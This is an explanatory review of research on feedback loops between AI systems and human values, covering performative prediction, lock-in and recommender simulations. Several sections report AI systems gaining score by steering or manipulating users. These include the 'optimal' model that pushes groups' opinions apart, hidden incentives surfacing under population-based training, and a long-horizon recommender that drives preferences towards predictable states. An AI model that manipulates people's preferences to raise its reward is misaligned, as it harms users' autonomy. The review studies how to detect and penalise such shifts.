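# Simulating how human values and AI systems change each other over time

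## What is being simulated, and what would count as a speed-up, a stall or a distortion?

Developers train AI systems on what people choose, write and approve of. People then use those systems to help decide what to choose, write and approve of, and the systems learn from them again. Researchers call this a feedback loop. It could affect moral values because people now bring moral questions to large language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude). Societies' views of right and wrong have changed a great deal over the centuries and presumably will keep changing. A system that takes part in millions of conversations could speed up that change, stall it, or send it in a direction it would not otherwise have taken. A small number of studies try to find out which to expect by simulating populations that interact with a simulated AI system and tracking the simulated people's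 values over many rounds.

### The two arrows of the loop

The first arrow runs from people to the model. Developers first train a language model on a vast amount of human text, which already carries its writers' values. They then adjust the model with preference data, which consists of people's choices, ratings or comparisons. The usual technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, call arguably the most common approach to making AI systems do what people want. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF as having three parts. First, people compare answers and mark the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments and give any answer a score. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, with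 a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

The reward model rests on a theory of how people choose. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the most common version, in which the probability that a person picks option c grows exponentially with its expected utility U:

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows they get closer to always picking the best option. For two answers A and B with scores r(A) and r(B), the formula becomes P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B)))). With β = 1, an answer that scores one point higher should win about 73% of comparisons. Training finds the scores that best explain many recorded choices. The formula has no term for the date, what the person has recently been reading, or who wrote it.

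The second arrow is the model's influence on people. Recommender systems, which pick the next video or article, influence users through what they show and leave out. Chatbots give advice. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, write that people now ask them about matters including symptoms, contracts, retirement savings, failing relationships and ethical dilemmas. They concede that most of the evidence covers what people intend or report and does not yet establish how often people act on a model's answer with little checking. Writing assistants supply wording, and Tomašev and colleagues cite a randomised experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy issues.

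Models learn from people and also influence them, so the next model trains on data from people whom the last one has already influenced. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno distinguish this feedback loop from model collapse, the loss of information that occurs when developers train models on text that other models produced. Developers can counter model collapse by keeping old data, filtering out machine-written text, or paying people to write something new. None of these measures undoes the models' influence on people, since those who write the new text may have been taking a chatbot's advice for years.

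Standard training does not account for this. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, observe that existing methods represent human preferences with a single, fixed reward function. Real preferences drift constantly, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, argue that developers mistakenly treat feedback as an independent source of truth when the model has helped shape it. According to *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026), even research on models that train repeatedly on their own outputs, with people selecting which outputs to keep, has mostly assumed that this process does not affect those people's preferences.

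Assuming that preferences stay fixed is convenient because it gives training a definite target, and it probably does little harm in a single short round of training. If preferences can change, however, someone has to decide which of a person's preferences count. Carroll and colleagues imagine a user, Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to order something like a burger, so the assistant has to override either her earlier instruction or her new request.

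Their second example shows what can go wrong when a developer ignores the problem. A system can either show a man named Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't yet believe the theories and would rate the first exposure at −100. Exposure turns him into a believer, who rates each further exposure at +100. If the developer adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, the total favours converting him from the third step onwards. If the developer instead freezes the ratings Bob gave at the outset, and Bob was already a believer then, the best policy by those ratings is to keep him one. Collecting new ratings may not help, because Bob the believer will ask for more conspiracy theories. This is lock-in in a single person, a state in which one set of values or beliefs dominates and contrary evidence or argument no longer dislodges it. Retraining can also settle on a model that best fits the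 data its own use produces, which theorists call a performatively stable model.

### Preferences, values, beliefs and moral progress

The loop between people and AI systems mostly carries preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat a preference as only an ordering of two options, which can be read as a disposition to choose, a liking or a considered judgement. People construct their preferences case by case from their values, which are richer concepts such as honesty, helpfulness or health, and from their beliefs about the facts. Suppose a rater who used to favour recipes with octopus starts to mark them down. She may have come to care more about animals, or she may have cared all along and only now read that octopuses feel pain. The preference data look the same in both cases, so a reward model trained on them cannot separate a new value from a new belief.

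Moral change here means a lasting shift in what a population holds to be right or wrong, whether or not the shift is an improvement. Moral progress is a change for the better, so identifying it requires a standard. Sauer, Blunden and colleagues (2021) survey the philosophical debate in *Moral progress* and find that philosophers disagree about the standard. Peter Singer judges progress by whether people take the interests of a wider circle of beings into account, while Martha Nussbaum prefers a list of ten capabilities, from bodily health to play, that every person should have.

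Buchanan and Powell's account in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018) does not depend on settling this. They argue that a claim of moral progress has a descriptive element (a change occurred) and a normative one (the result is morally better, other things being equal). They judge "better" against the status quo, not by distance from a final ideal. In their most demanding sense, the change must also involve people's moral capacities (their reasoning, sympathies and grasp of moral concepts). Homicide rates in Europe have fallen roughly fiftyfold since about 1450, but if stronger states and growing markets explain the initial fall, it was morally welcome without requiring anyone to become morally better. The emperor Caracalla's extension of Roman citizenship to free adult men across the empire in 212 may also fall short of this sense, since some historians suspect that he wanted taxes and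 soldiers. Buchanan and Powell accept a weaker sense of progress that would include Caracalla's reform, but not a fall in disease that no human motive brought about.

This distinction matters for simulating moral change because a simulation can supply only the descriptive element. It can show how support for a norm changes, but not whether the norm deserves that support. A researcher who takes present-day values as the standard will rate highly any AI system that moves a population towards them. Buchanan and Powell give a reason to distrust such ratings: earlier generations were often wrong about morality, and the sources of their errors are still with us, so any current list of valid norms is provisional.

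How a population comes to accept a norm matters as well as which norm it accepts. An assistant might lead a population to adopt a better norm through flattery, without anyone weighing a reason for it. The curve of support could look exactly like one produced by decades of argument, but only the change produced by argument would be moral progress in the demanding sense. A simulation that records only the level of support will not show this difference.

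### Three departures from a baseline

To say that an AI system influenced somebody, Carroll and colleagues point out, one has to say relative to what. Their answer is the way the person's evaluations would have evolved if the system had always done nothing. Formally this is a probability distribution over paths, and the system has influenced the person if its behaviour leads to a different distribution. The same idea carries over to a population. The no-AI baseline is the path that the population's values would have taken without the AI system, and the three outcomes are departures from it:

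- In a speed-up, the population reaches the baseline's destination sooner.
- In a stall, it reaches that destination later or never.
- In a distortion, it ends up somewhere else, or with less variety.

Suppose that without AI, support for the norm that it is wrong to cage laying hens would rise from 20% to 80% of a population in 60 years and then level off. The other three columns show what might happen with an AI system present. All the figures are made up.

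| Year | No-AI baseline | Speed-up | Stall | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 15 | 33% | 50% | 23% | 33% |
| 30 | 50% | 80% | 26% | 50% |
| 45 | 67% | 80% | 30% | 30% |
| 60 | 80% | 80% | 33% | 10% |

In the speed-up, the population reaches 80% support 30 years earlier than in the baseline. In the stall, opinion moves in the same direction at about a quarter of the baseline pace and would take about 240 years to reach 80%. In the distortion, support follows the baseline for a generation and then collapses, because people settle on the rival norm that cages are acceptable if breeders produce hens that do not mind them.

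A single curve does not always separate the outcomes this clearly. If support stayed at 33% permanently, that could be called a stall or a distortion, depending on whether people had stopped changing their views or had adopted a different one. The curve may also not show a loss of variety in people's reasons. Support could reach 80% on schedule with nearly everyone holding the norm for the same reason, whereas without AI some would have cited suffering, others religious duty and others food safety. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno think a society needs such diversity to correct its errors, so losing it could matter even if support reaches the expected level.

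The baseline is a point of comparison, not an ideal, so faster movement towards a cruel norm still counts as a speed-up. Carroll and colleagues warn that the natural course of a person's preferences need not be a good one, and that a system held strictly to it could never help anybody improve on it. Gibbard, in his review of *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, summarises the book's thesis that people tend to widen their moral concern when conditions are mild and to narrow it when conditions are harsh, or when demagogues persuade them that conditions are harsh. Moral concern might therefore narrow over the next 60 years even without AI, and an AI system that stalled the narrowing would do some good.

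The baseline is also hard to find. Carroll and colleagues admit that "doing nothing" is hard to define for a real system. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno go further and question whether a human population untouched by AI still exists to sample from. People who never use a chatbot still have colleagues, teachers and newspapers that do.

### Why simulate at all

Observation alone cannot supply both paths, because each society has only one history, and until very recently that history did not include AI. Historical records can show how opinion on slavery or women's suffrage changed, but not how it would have changed if most people had consulted the same AI assistant. A controlled trial would need many societies isolated from one another, random assignment of the AI system to some of them, and two or three generations of follow-up, yet developers replace their models every few months. Shorter experiments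 are possible and useful, but they usually test one causal link at a time.

In a simulation, a researcher can let people and an AI system influence each other for thousands of steps, then run the same population again with the AI switched off. Tomašev and colleagues do this by setting the assistant's influence to zero, which gives them a "free user" to compare with the rest. But the baseline belongs to an artificial population and is only as credible as the rules that govern its members. The result is a conditional claim about what follows if people respond to the system, and the system learns from them, in the ways the simulation assumes.

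The simulations fall into three families, according to what stands in for a person:

- In the first, simple equations govern each simulated agent. Tomašev and colleagues, who by default follow 1,000 pairs of users and assistants, recommend such models as a cheap way to narrow down the questions before anyone pays for richer simulations.
- In the second, a language model plays each person in words, as in the lock-in study by Qiu and colleagues, where 100 agents state an opinion, consult a central authority that has read all their opinions, and revise.
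- In the third, researchers train a language model further on the writing of a particular time or group to obtain a human proxy model, as Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, did for nine centuries of mostly English text, with recorded history as the baseline.

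## What happens when a model is retrained on a population it has changed?

The simplest mathematical account of the feedback loop treats a population as a source of data that depend on which model is in use, without representing what people think. Researchers call it performative prediction when using a model changes the data it is meant to predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) sets out the theory for machine learning with examples such as lending. A bank that expects a customer to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper is not about moral values, but the theory also fits an assistant that learns what people approve of and then advises them.

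The problem predates machine learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, trace it to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast would change the economy and so make itself wrong. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, replied that a public forecast can still come true. Suppose a newspaper forecasts what share of people will support a norm, and the forecast sways some of them. If a graph of actual support against forecast support, both from 0% to 100%, has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and at that point the forecast matches the outcome. This proves that a self-consistent forecast exists, but gives no reason to think that a society would want that outcome.

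### Stable models and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues replace the single forecast with a model whose settings form a list of numbers, θ. Their main device is the distribution map D(θ), which assigns to each possible model the data that people would produce if developers deployed it. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly model θ does on a data point z. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that its own use produces:

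PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θ)

The model appears twice because it determines both the predictions and the population they are about. Developers usually do not know D, so they retrain repeatedly. They collect data under the current model, fit the best model to those data, deploy it and start again.

θ(t+1) = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θ(t))

Retraining leaves a performatively stable model unchanged. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all models, where each model is judged on the data that results from deploying it. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out that stability is much easier to check than optimality. To check stability, a developer only has to retrain the model and see whether it changes, whereas checking optimality requires knowing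 how people would respond to every other model.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. The same arithmetic works for people. Imagine a population that is half urban (X = +1) and half rural (X = −1), and let Y = 1 if a person approves of some norm. The chance of approval is

P(Y = 1) = 1/2 + μX + εθX

Here μ is the base lean, which separates the two groups even without a model, and ε is the feedback strength. The model predicts 1/2 + θX, and the loss is the squared error. In this example, μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3. In the no-AI baseline, 60% of urban people and 40% of rural people approve.

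A model with θ = 0 predicts 50% for everyone and has no effect. The data then have a lean of 0.1, so developers retrain to θ = 0.1. Those predictions raise the population's lean to 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.13, so the next model has θ = 0.13. The one after that has θ = 0.139, and repeated retraining settles at θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.143. The optimal model minimizes the performative risk, 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², and has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.25.

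| Model | Model's lean θ | Population's lean | Urban approval | Rural approval | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 0 | 0.100 | 60.0% | 40.0% | 0.250 |
| Stable | 0.143 | 0.143 | 64.3% | 35.7% | 0.230 |
| Optimal | 0.250 | 0.175 | 67.5% | 32.5% | 0.225 |

The optimal model is wrong about both groups. For example, it predicts 75% approval among urban people when the true figure is 67.5%. It still has the lowest error because its exaggerated predictions push the groups' approval rates further apart, and people are easier to predict when opinion in their group is more lopsided. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. On data collected under the stable model, the optimal model's error is 0.011 higher than the stable model's. Once developers deploy the optimal model, people's views shift and its error falls by 0.016, which leaves it 0.005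 below the stable model's.

Plain retraining would therefore never choose the optimal model in this example. Developers would have to try different models and keep whichever did best after people had reacted. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) analyses a method of this kind, in which developers give slightly different models to two halves of the population and move towards the one with the lower error. This resembles the A/B tests that online companies routinely run. A company that judged these tests by predictive accuracy could, if it ran them for long enough, end up steering people without anyone deciding to.

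Retraining alone also causes a distortion relative to the baseline, widening the gap between the groups from 20 percentage points to almost 29. Total approval is 50% in every row of the table, so a researcher who tracked only that total would miss the change.

### A resting point can be a bad place to rest

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data that such a model produces contains no evidence against it. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, point out that a stable model can be far from optimal. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gives an extreme example, in which the share of people who do something is one percentage point above the prediction if the prediction is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. A model that randomly alternates between predicting 50% and predicting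 slightly more is right on average, and passes essentially every statistical test of whether its predictions match outcomes. Yet its squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible in this example. A model that always predicts 0%, or always predicts 100%, has a squared error of only 0.01, because almost everyone does what it predicts.

If the models in this example predict approval of a norm, their error has little to do with what is good for the population. The model with the largest error leaves people evenly divided. The two with the smallest error produce 99% agreement, one for the norm and one against it, and accuracy gives no reason to prefer either. "Optimal" in this theory means best for whoever wants accurate predictions. A society that values disagreement might well prefer the model with the largest error.

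### When retraining settles down

In the coin example, each round of retraining leaves 30% of the remaining distance to the stable model: 0.143, then 0.043, then 0.013. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges like this from any starting model if

ε < γ/β

The three quantities have fairly intuitive meanings:

- ε, the sensitivity, is how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit. The measure of movement is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into another as if both were piles of soil.
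- γ, the strong convexity of the loss, is how sharply the loss curves upwards around the best model. A high γ means that the data single out one model clearly.
- β, the smoothness of the loss, is how much a change in the data can alter the slope of the loss, and so how hard new data can pull on the model. A smoother loss has a lower β.

Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If this number is below 1, the effect of people's reactions shrinks with each retraining, and the model approaches the stable one. Perdomo and colleagues also show that the stable and optimal models are close together when the model influences people only weakly, so a developer who keeps retraining gets nearly the lowest error possible.

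When the condition fails, retraining may still converge, but it is not guaranteed to. The model can diverge, with each change in the data causing a larger change in the next model. It can also cycle. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts one half or more and 1 whenever it predicts less, like a public that rejects whatever it hears is popular. Retraining then alternates between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable model exists. If the loss is a straight line, with no curvature to limit how far the model moves, even a very weak influence can make it jump endlessly between extremes.

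Developers could try to restore the condition by raising γ, for instance by adding a penalty that keeps the model close to some default. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) warn that this may remove the meaningful resting points along with the instability.

### Populations that remember

The basic theory assumes that people have no memory, which is usually unrealistic for moral views. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that the population reacts to each model as if it were the first one deployed. In the coin example, if developers replaced the stable model with one that predicts 50% for everybody, the two groups would return to 60% and 40% in a single round, no matter how many years they had spent further apart.

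*Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) adds memory by letting the population's next state depend on its current state as well as on the model. The update is d(t) = Tr(d(t−1); θ(t)), where d is the data distribution, θ is the model and Tr is a fixed transition rule. A resting point now consists of a model and a population, where the model best fits the population and the population stays the same under the model.

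In one version of the rule, the population moves only a share δ of the way towards its full response each round. In the coin example with δ = 0.1, the population's lean still approaches 0.143, but the gap shrinks by 7% a round instead of 70%, so covering half the distance takes about ten rounds. In the first round after developers deploy a model fitted to the baseline, the lean moves from 0.100 to 0.103. The eventual shift is fourteen times as large. A short experiment on a slowly changing population could therefore measure the first round accurately, find almost no influence, and miss most of the effect.

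Memory can also prevent retraining from converging. Brown and colleagues give an example in which the next data point equals 1 plus ε times the current data point plus ε times the model. With ε = 0.6 and no memory term, each retraining would shrink the gap between successive models to 60% of its size. With the memory term, the retrained model equals the current data point, so the next data point is 1 plus 1.2 times the current one, and the gap grows by 20% each round. The general condition for convergence becomes ε(1 + β/γ) < 1, which is stricter than the condition without memory.

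Some people respond later than others. Brown and colleagues simulated three groups of loan applicants, each a copy of the same 18,357 real credit records. One group reacted to the current model and the others to older ones. Over the first ten rounds, the quickest group received about 2% more favourable predictions than the slowest. Retraining every round reached the resting point sooner than waiting for all groups to catch up, although waiting could take fewer retrainings. If heavy users of an assistant absorb its values years before everyone else, developers would also be training on reactions to several generations of models.

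Moral views change for many reasons besides AI, and Lee and Zrnic extend the theory to cover outside causes. They model the data as a blend, (1 − α)D(θ) + αP, where P drifts over time for reasons unrelated to the model and α is P's share. A larger α weakens the feedback, so retraining can work with a more sensitive population, but the stable model now moves as P moves. Lee and Zrnic prove that retraining keeps up with slow drift and can fall far behind fast drift. In their simulations, which also use credit records, a large outside share helped when P stood still and hurt when it jumped at random. Because the framework assumes the model cannot affect P, it can show a model lagging behind moral change but not one holding back the outside causes of that change.

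### Stability without weak influence

Anagnostides and colleagues showed in 2026 that when a model affects its population strongly enough to push εβ/γ even slightly above 1, finding even one stable model is as hard in general as finding a Nash equilibrium of an arbitrary game, a task for which computer scientists do not expect an efficient method. This holds even for squared error and a population that responds in a simple linear way. A stable model may therefore exist that no developer can find.

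In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) avoid the difficulty by using a mixture of models instead of a single one. The models come from a "no-regret" algorithm. Regret is the algorithm's total loss over all rounds minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight, and "no regret" means that the average regret per round shrinks to zero. Farina and Perdomo prove that if developers pick at random from all the models the algorithm has produced, making a new pick for each prediction, the mixture is approximately stable, meaning that no fixed model would have done noticeably better on the data the mixture generates. The proof needs no assumption about how people respond, and a version of it covers populations whose state depends on the whole history of models.

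The contrarian public shows both the strength and the limits of this result. Suppose developers retrain on all the data collected so far, not only the latest round. Starting from 0, the predictions run 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on, approaching one half. The model no longer swings endlessly between 0 and 1, but the public soon goes back to switching between total acceptance and total rejection every round. A stable mixture is therefore weak evidence that a population's values have settled.

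Deploying models also takes time. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) observe that a large social media platform might release a new model only a few dozen times a year. They give a procedure that finds a stable mixture in roughly d × log(1/a) deployments, where d is the number of settings in the model and a is the permitted error. They also prove that in the worst case no procedure can do much better when a is small. If influence is weak enough that εβ/γ is at most 1, averaging the settings of the models in the mixture gives a single stable model.

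This is an exponential improvement on earlier methods in how the number of deployments grows with the accuracy required, but the number is still large. Ignoring constants, a model with 1,000 settings and a permitted error of 0.001 would need about 7,000 deployments, which would take nearly 200 years at three a month. Language models have billions of settings. The guarantee also does not carry over to them directly, because the procedure requires convex training losses and theirs are not convex.

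### Which assumptions a moral population would break

The most doubtful assumption in the early theory is that a model's influence on the population is weak and smooth. Farina and Perdomo call this "patently false in practice", because institutions often act on a cutoff. If a school gives extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, outcomes jump at that point. An assistant that refuses requests above some level of predicted disapproval would also produce a jump, and a small retraining could change its answer to a moral question for millions of users at once. Public opinion may also have thresholds, if people change their minds only after enough others have.

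The theory also assumes a fixed rule of response, meaning that the same population facing the same model always reacts in the same way, even when the theory accounts for memory. People who have learned to distrust an assistant, or who have heard its best argument twenty times, might react differently. A sufficiently detailed description of the population could include this history, but then nobody could estimate the rule. Brown and colleagues concede that an institution has no clear way to verify that a fixed rule exists or how sensitive it is, and they recommend reading their theorems as conditional statements.

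The convergence theorems are not evidence that lock-in is unlikely, because they assume a condition that rules out the kind of lock-in where an early accident decides which values win. When the condition holds, the process ends at the same resting point whatever values the population started with, and the past of a population left under any one model eventually stops affecting it. When the condition fails, there may be several resting points, and the starting point can matter a great deal.

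Several developers now train assistants on overlapping populations, which makes the early condition harder to meet. An earlier result that Farina and Perdomo describe requires the squares of all developers' εβ/γ values to add up to less than 1. Even if each value is only 0.4, the condition holds for at most six developers. Stable mixtures again avoid this problem if every developer uses a no-regret algorithm.

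The experiments in this literature are far from simulating moral change. Perdomo and colleagues, Brown and colleagues, and Lee and Zrnic all start from credit records and specify a rule for how applicants react. In Perdomo and colleagues' simulation, applicants adjust details such as their number of open credit lines to look safer, while their actual record of default stays the same. This models people who learn to give the answers a system rewards, whereas people whose values had changed would give those answers sincerely.

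## What did simulations of recommender systems show about shifting preferences?

Researchers who study recommender systems have built simulations in which a recommender decides what each simulated user sees, and what the user sees changes their preferences. The loan applicants in the performative prediction experiments also react to a model, but they have no tastes or opinions for it to change. The recommended items are usually news stories, films or office supplies, so the simulations aren't directly about morality. But the work includes an early attempt to measure how far a system has moved people's preferences from where they would have gone without it.

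### Following a taste can narrow it

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, simulated a single user and a pool of 100 items. The user's interest in each item is a number, which the formula used in reward models converts into the probability of a click. The probability is 50% at an interest of 0 and increases with interest. For most of the items relevant here, clicking an item raises the user's interest in it by a small step, and seeing it without clicking lowers that interest by the same step. Interest that starts at +1 therefore tends to rise, and interest that starts at −1 tends to fall. For some items the step is negative, so a click lowers interest and no click raises it.

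Jiang and colleagues simulated five recommenders for 5,000 rounds, each showing five items at a time. With four of them, the user's strongest interests and the items shown quickly narrowed to the same five items. The user's interests moved fastest under a recommender that always picked the items with the strongest reinforcing effect. The next fastest was a recommender that was given the user's exact current interests and showed the top five items, followed by two standard methods that learn from clicks while also trying less familiar items. Interests moved slowest under a recommender that chose items at random.

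The second of these recommenders always showed the user what they liked most at that moment, and was not designed to change their preferences. Because it was perfectly accurate, the narrowing happened faster than under the methods that had to learn. A little random error sped it up further, because the recommender then happened to show items that reinforced themselves more quickly. Only larger errors slowed the narrowing.

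Jiang and colleagues also prove that if an interest has some chance of rising when it is high and of falling when it is low, then showing the item forever will eventually push the interest past any limit, and the recommender can affect only how fast this happens. They suggest continuing to explore at random and adding new items, ideally so that the pool grows in proportion to time, so that no single item has to be shown repeatedly. In the simulations, both recommenders with perfect knowledge still drove interests to extremes when the pool grew this fast, while the other three did not.

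This model has one user, so it cannot show whether people grow more alike. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) examines that question with a range of simulated recommenders. "Confounding" means that the training data reflect earlier recommendations as well as users' own preferences. In the simulations, confounding made users' behaviour more alike without a matching increase in benefit to them.

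### Gaining from changed users without being told to

A recommender that developers score on predicting clicks can raise its score by steering its users, as in the coin example, as well as by learning about them. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, point out that the incentive to steer can exist without having any effect. If training rewards each prediction separately, it never credits the part of the system that changed a user for the later benefit. The paper calls such an incentive hidden and examines what might reveal it.

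One of their tests is a prisoner's dilemma that a program plays against its own past self. Cooperating lowers the current round's reward by half a point and raises the next round's by a full point. A program that always cooperates averages 0 points per round, and one that always defects averages −1/2. A program trained only on the current round's reward should learn to defect, and with ordinary training it did.

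Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many programs side by side and periodically replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Programs that happened to cooperate scored better, so the outer loop copied them. Cooperation often became common in large populations, although the reward formula had not changed.

A similar effect appeared in a toy news recommender. In the simulation, showing a type of article raises users' interest in it, and users who dislike the top article visit less often. With an outer loop over 20 recommenders, accuracy improved sooner, and users' interests changed faster and further. The user base typically narrowed to a single type of person within a few hundred steps. The extra change in users appeared only in recommenders with more than about 60% accuracy. Below that level, users changed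 less with the outer loop than without it.

Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive again by rotating the recommenders among separate copies of the environment, so that none would benefit from the changes it had caused. This largely worked in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the news simulation. They stress that they built their simulated users to shift, so the experiment shows only that the training method affects how much those users shift. This still matters for real companies, whose A/B tests can act as an outer loop.

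### Three recommenders and their effects on the same users

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, wanted developers to be able to forecast such changes before releasing a recommender. (Carroll also led the later work on changing reward functions, with its examples of Alice and Bob.) In their experiments, a user's preferences are a direction on a circle, and so is each item. An item is worth most to a user when the two directions match, and its value is negative when they point opposite ways. Each round has four steps:

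1. The recommender presents a feed, which is a mix of items.
2. The user picks one. The chance of picking an item is proportional to its share of the feed times exp(β × its value to the user), with β as in the reward-model formula.
3. The user forms an expectation about future feeds that exaggerates whatever is common now, in proportion to the cube of each item's share. After a feed with two-thirds of item A and one-third of item B, the user expects eight-ninths A.
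4. The user adopts new preferences, and is likelier to adopt those that promise more satisfaction from the expected feed.

The last step adapts an economic theory by Bernheim and colleagues, in which people choose their preferences partly for convenience. Carroll and colleagues started all users near 130° on the circle and made users' choices less random near two other points, 80° and 270°. Users near 270° are the most predictable, so a recommender can get the most engagement from them.

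A myopic recommender, which maximises only the value of the next choice, pulled users' preferences part of the way towards 270°. A long-horizon recommender, trained with reinforcement learning to maximise total engagement, pulled them towards 270° much more strongly. Under a random feed, preferences stayed more spread out and drifted the other way, towards 80°.

Carroll and colleagues use that last path as their estimate of natural preference shifts, the changes that would happen without the recommender's steering. Ideally, they would measure how preferences evolve in a user who has direct access to all content and the capacity to take it in. Nobody can collect such data, so they use a feed that is at least not designed to steer the user.

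Developers can't observe real users' preferences, so they would also have to infer them. Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network on 7,500 simulated histories of ten rounds each, showing it only the feeds and the choices. The network outputs a probability for each possible preference. Training adjusts the network until the choice formula in step 2, applied to those preferences, makes the user's actual next choice likely. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the developer draws a feed from it, uses the network to simulate a choice, adds both to the history and repeats. Doing this many times with a random recommender gives the natural shift.

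The penalty values the items a user chose in three ways: by the preferences the user had by then (R), by the user's initial preferences (R₀) and by the preferences the user would have had under a random feed (Rₙ). If R is much higher than the other two, the user is content only because the system has changed them. Subtracting the two gaps, with weights ν₁ and ν₂, gives

R − ν₁(R − R₀) − ν₂(R − Rₙ) = (1 − ν₁ − ν₂)R + ν₁R₀ + ν₂Rₙ

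so the penalised recommender simply maximises a weighted sum of the three scores. Carroll and colleagues weighted them equally. The table gives the average scores over 1,000 simulated users, for recommenders that trained on users with the true dynamics.

| Recommender | By induced preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
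| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The unpenalised long-horizon system had the highest engagement of the four. But the items users ended up choosing scored about zero when judged by their initial preferences, and below zero when judged by the preferences they would otherwise have developed. Adding the penalty reduced engagement by about 30% and made both of the other scores clearly positive.

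The learned network ranked the systems correctly, but its score estimates were less reliable. When Carroll and colleagues used it instead of the true dynamics to evaluate the unpenalised long-horizon system, the system scored +2.05 by natural preferences, but its true score was −1.09. A developer relying on the network would have correctly ranked the penalised system higher, but would also have believed that the unpenalised one benefited users somewhat. The network worked better for training systems than for scoring them. A penalised system trained only on the network's simulated users still scored 5.48, 5.61 and 4.43 on users who followed the true dynamics.

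### How natural is a random feed?

Jiang and colleagues' random recommender also moved the user's interests, but more slowly. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) describes a stronger result from Hazla and colleagues (2019), who studied biased assimilation, in which people move towards content they already lean towards and away from content they lean against. If everyone sees the same randomly chosen content for long enough, the population almost surely polarises. A random feed may therefore have large effects of its own, and it is not much like life without a recommender, in which people choose their own newspapers and listen to their friends.

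The penalty has a second weakness, which matters more for values than for films. One of its two standards is what the user liked at the start, so it rewards a system for serving people's old preferences. The penalised long-horizon system scored higher by initial preferences than by current ones. Carroll and colleagues say they do not want a recommender that tries to keep people as they are, and they describe the penalty as deliberately cautious because it flags any unfamiliar change, including good ones. If an assistant used a similar penalty while its users were in the middle of a moral change, the penalty could stall that change.

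The results also depend on strong assumptions about users. Carroll and colleagues assume that the developer knows the choice formula, though moderate errors in it did little harm. Their users must pick something from every feed and cannot leave. They also acknowledge choosing a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to manipulate. The scores show that such manipulation can happen and that a penalty can reduce it, but they do not measure how common it is.

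### The 2026 simulations

The older simulations run on equations, but several newer ones use language models as the recommender, the users, or both. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) built simulated shoppers from the Amazon histories of 4,905 buyers of office products and 19,412 buyers of toys. A language model plays each shopper, picks one of five recommended products per cycle, and rewrites the shopper's profile every five cycles. The simulation runs for 15 cycles, and the recommender retrains after each one.

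Yang and colleagues compared two conventional recommenders, SASRec and Mamba4Rec, with two generative ones, TIGER and OneRec. Conventional recommenders score every product in the catalogue, while generative ones write out a short code for a product, with each part narrowing the choice further. The variety of product categories in each shopper's recommendations fell in nearly every case, as the older models would suggest, but generally more slowly with the generative systems.

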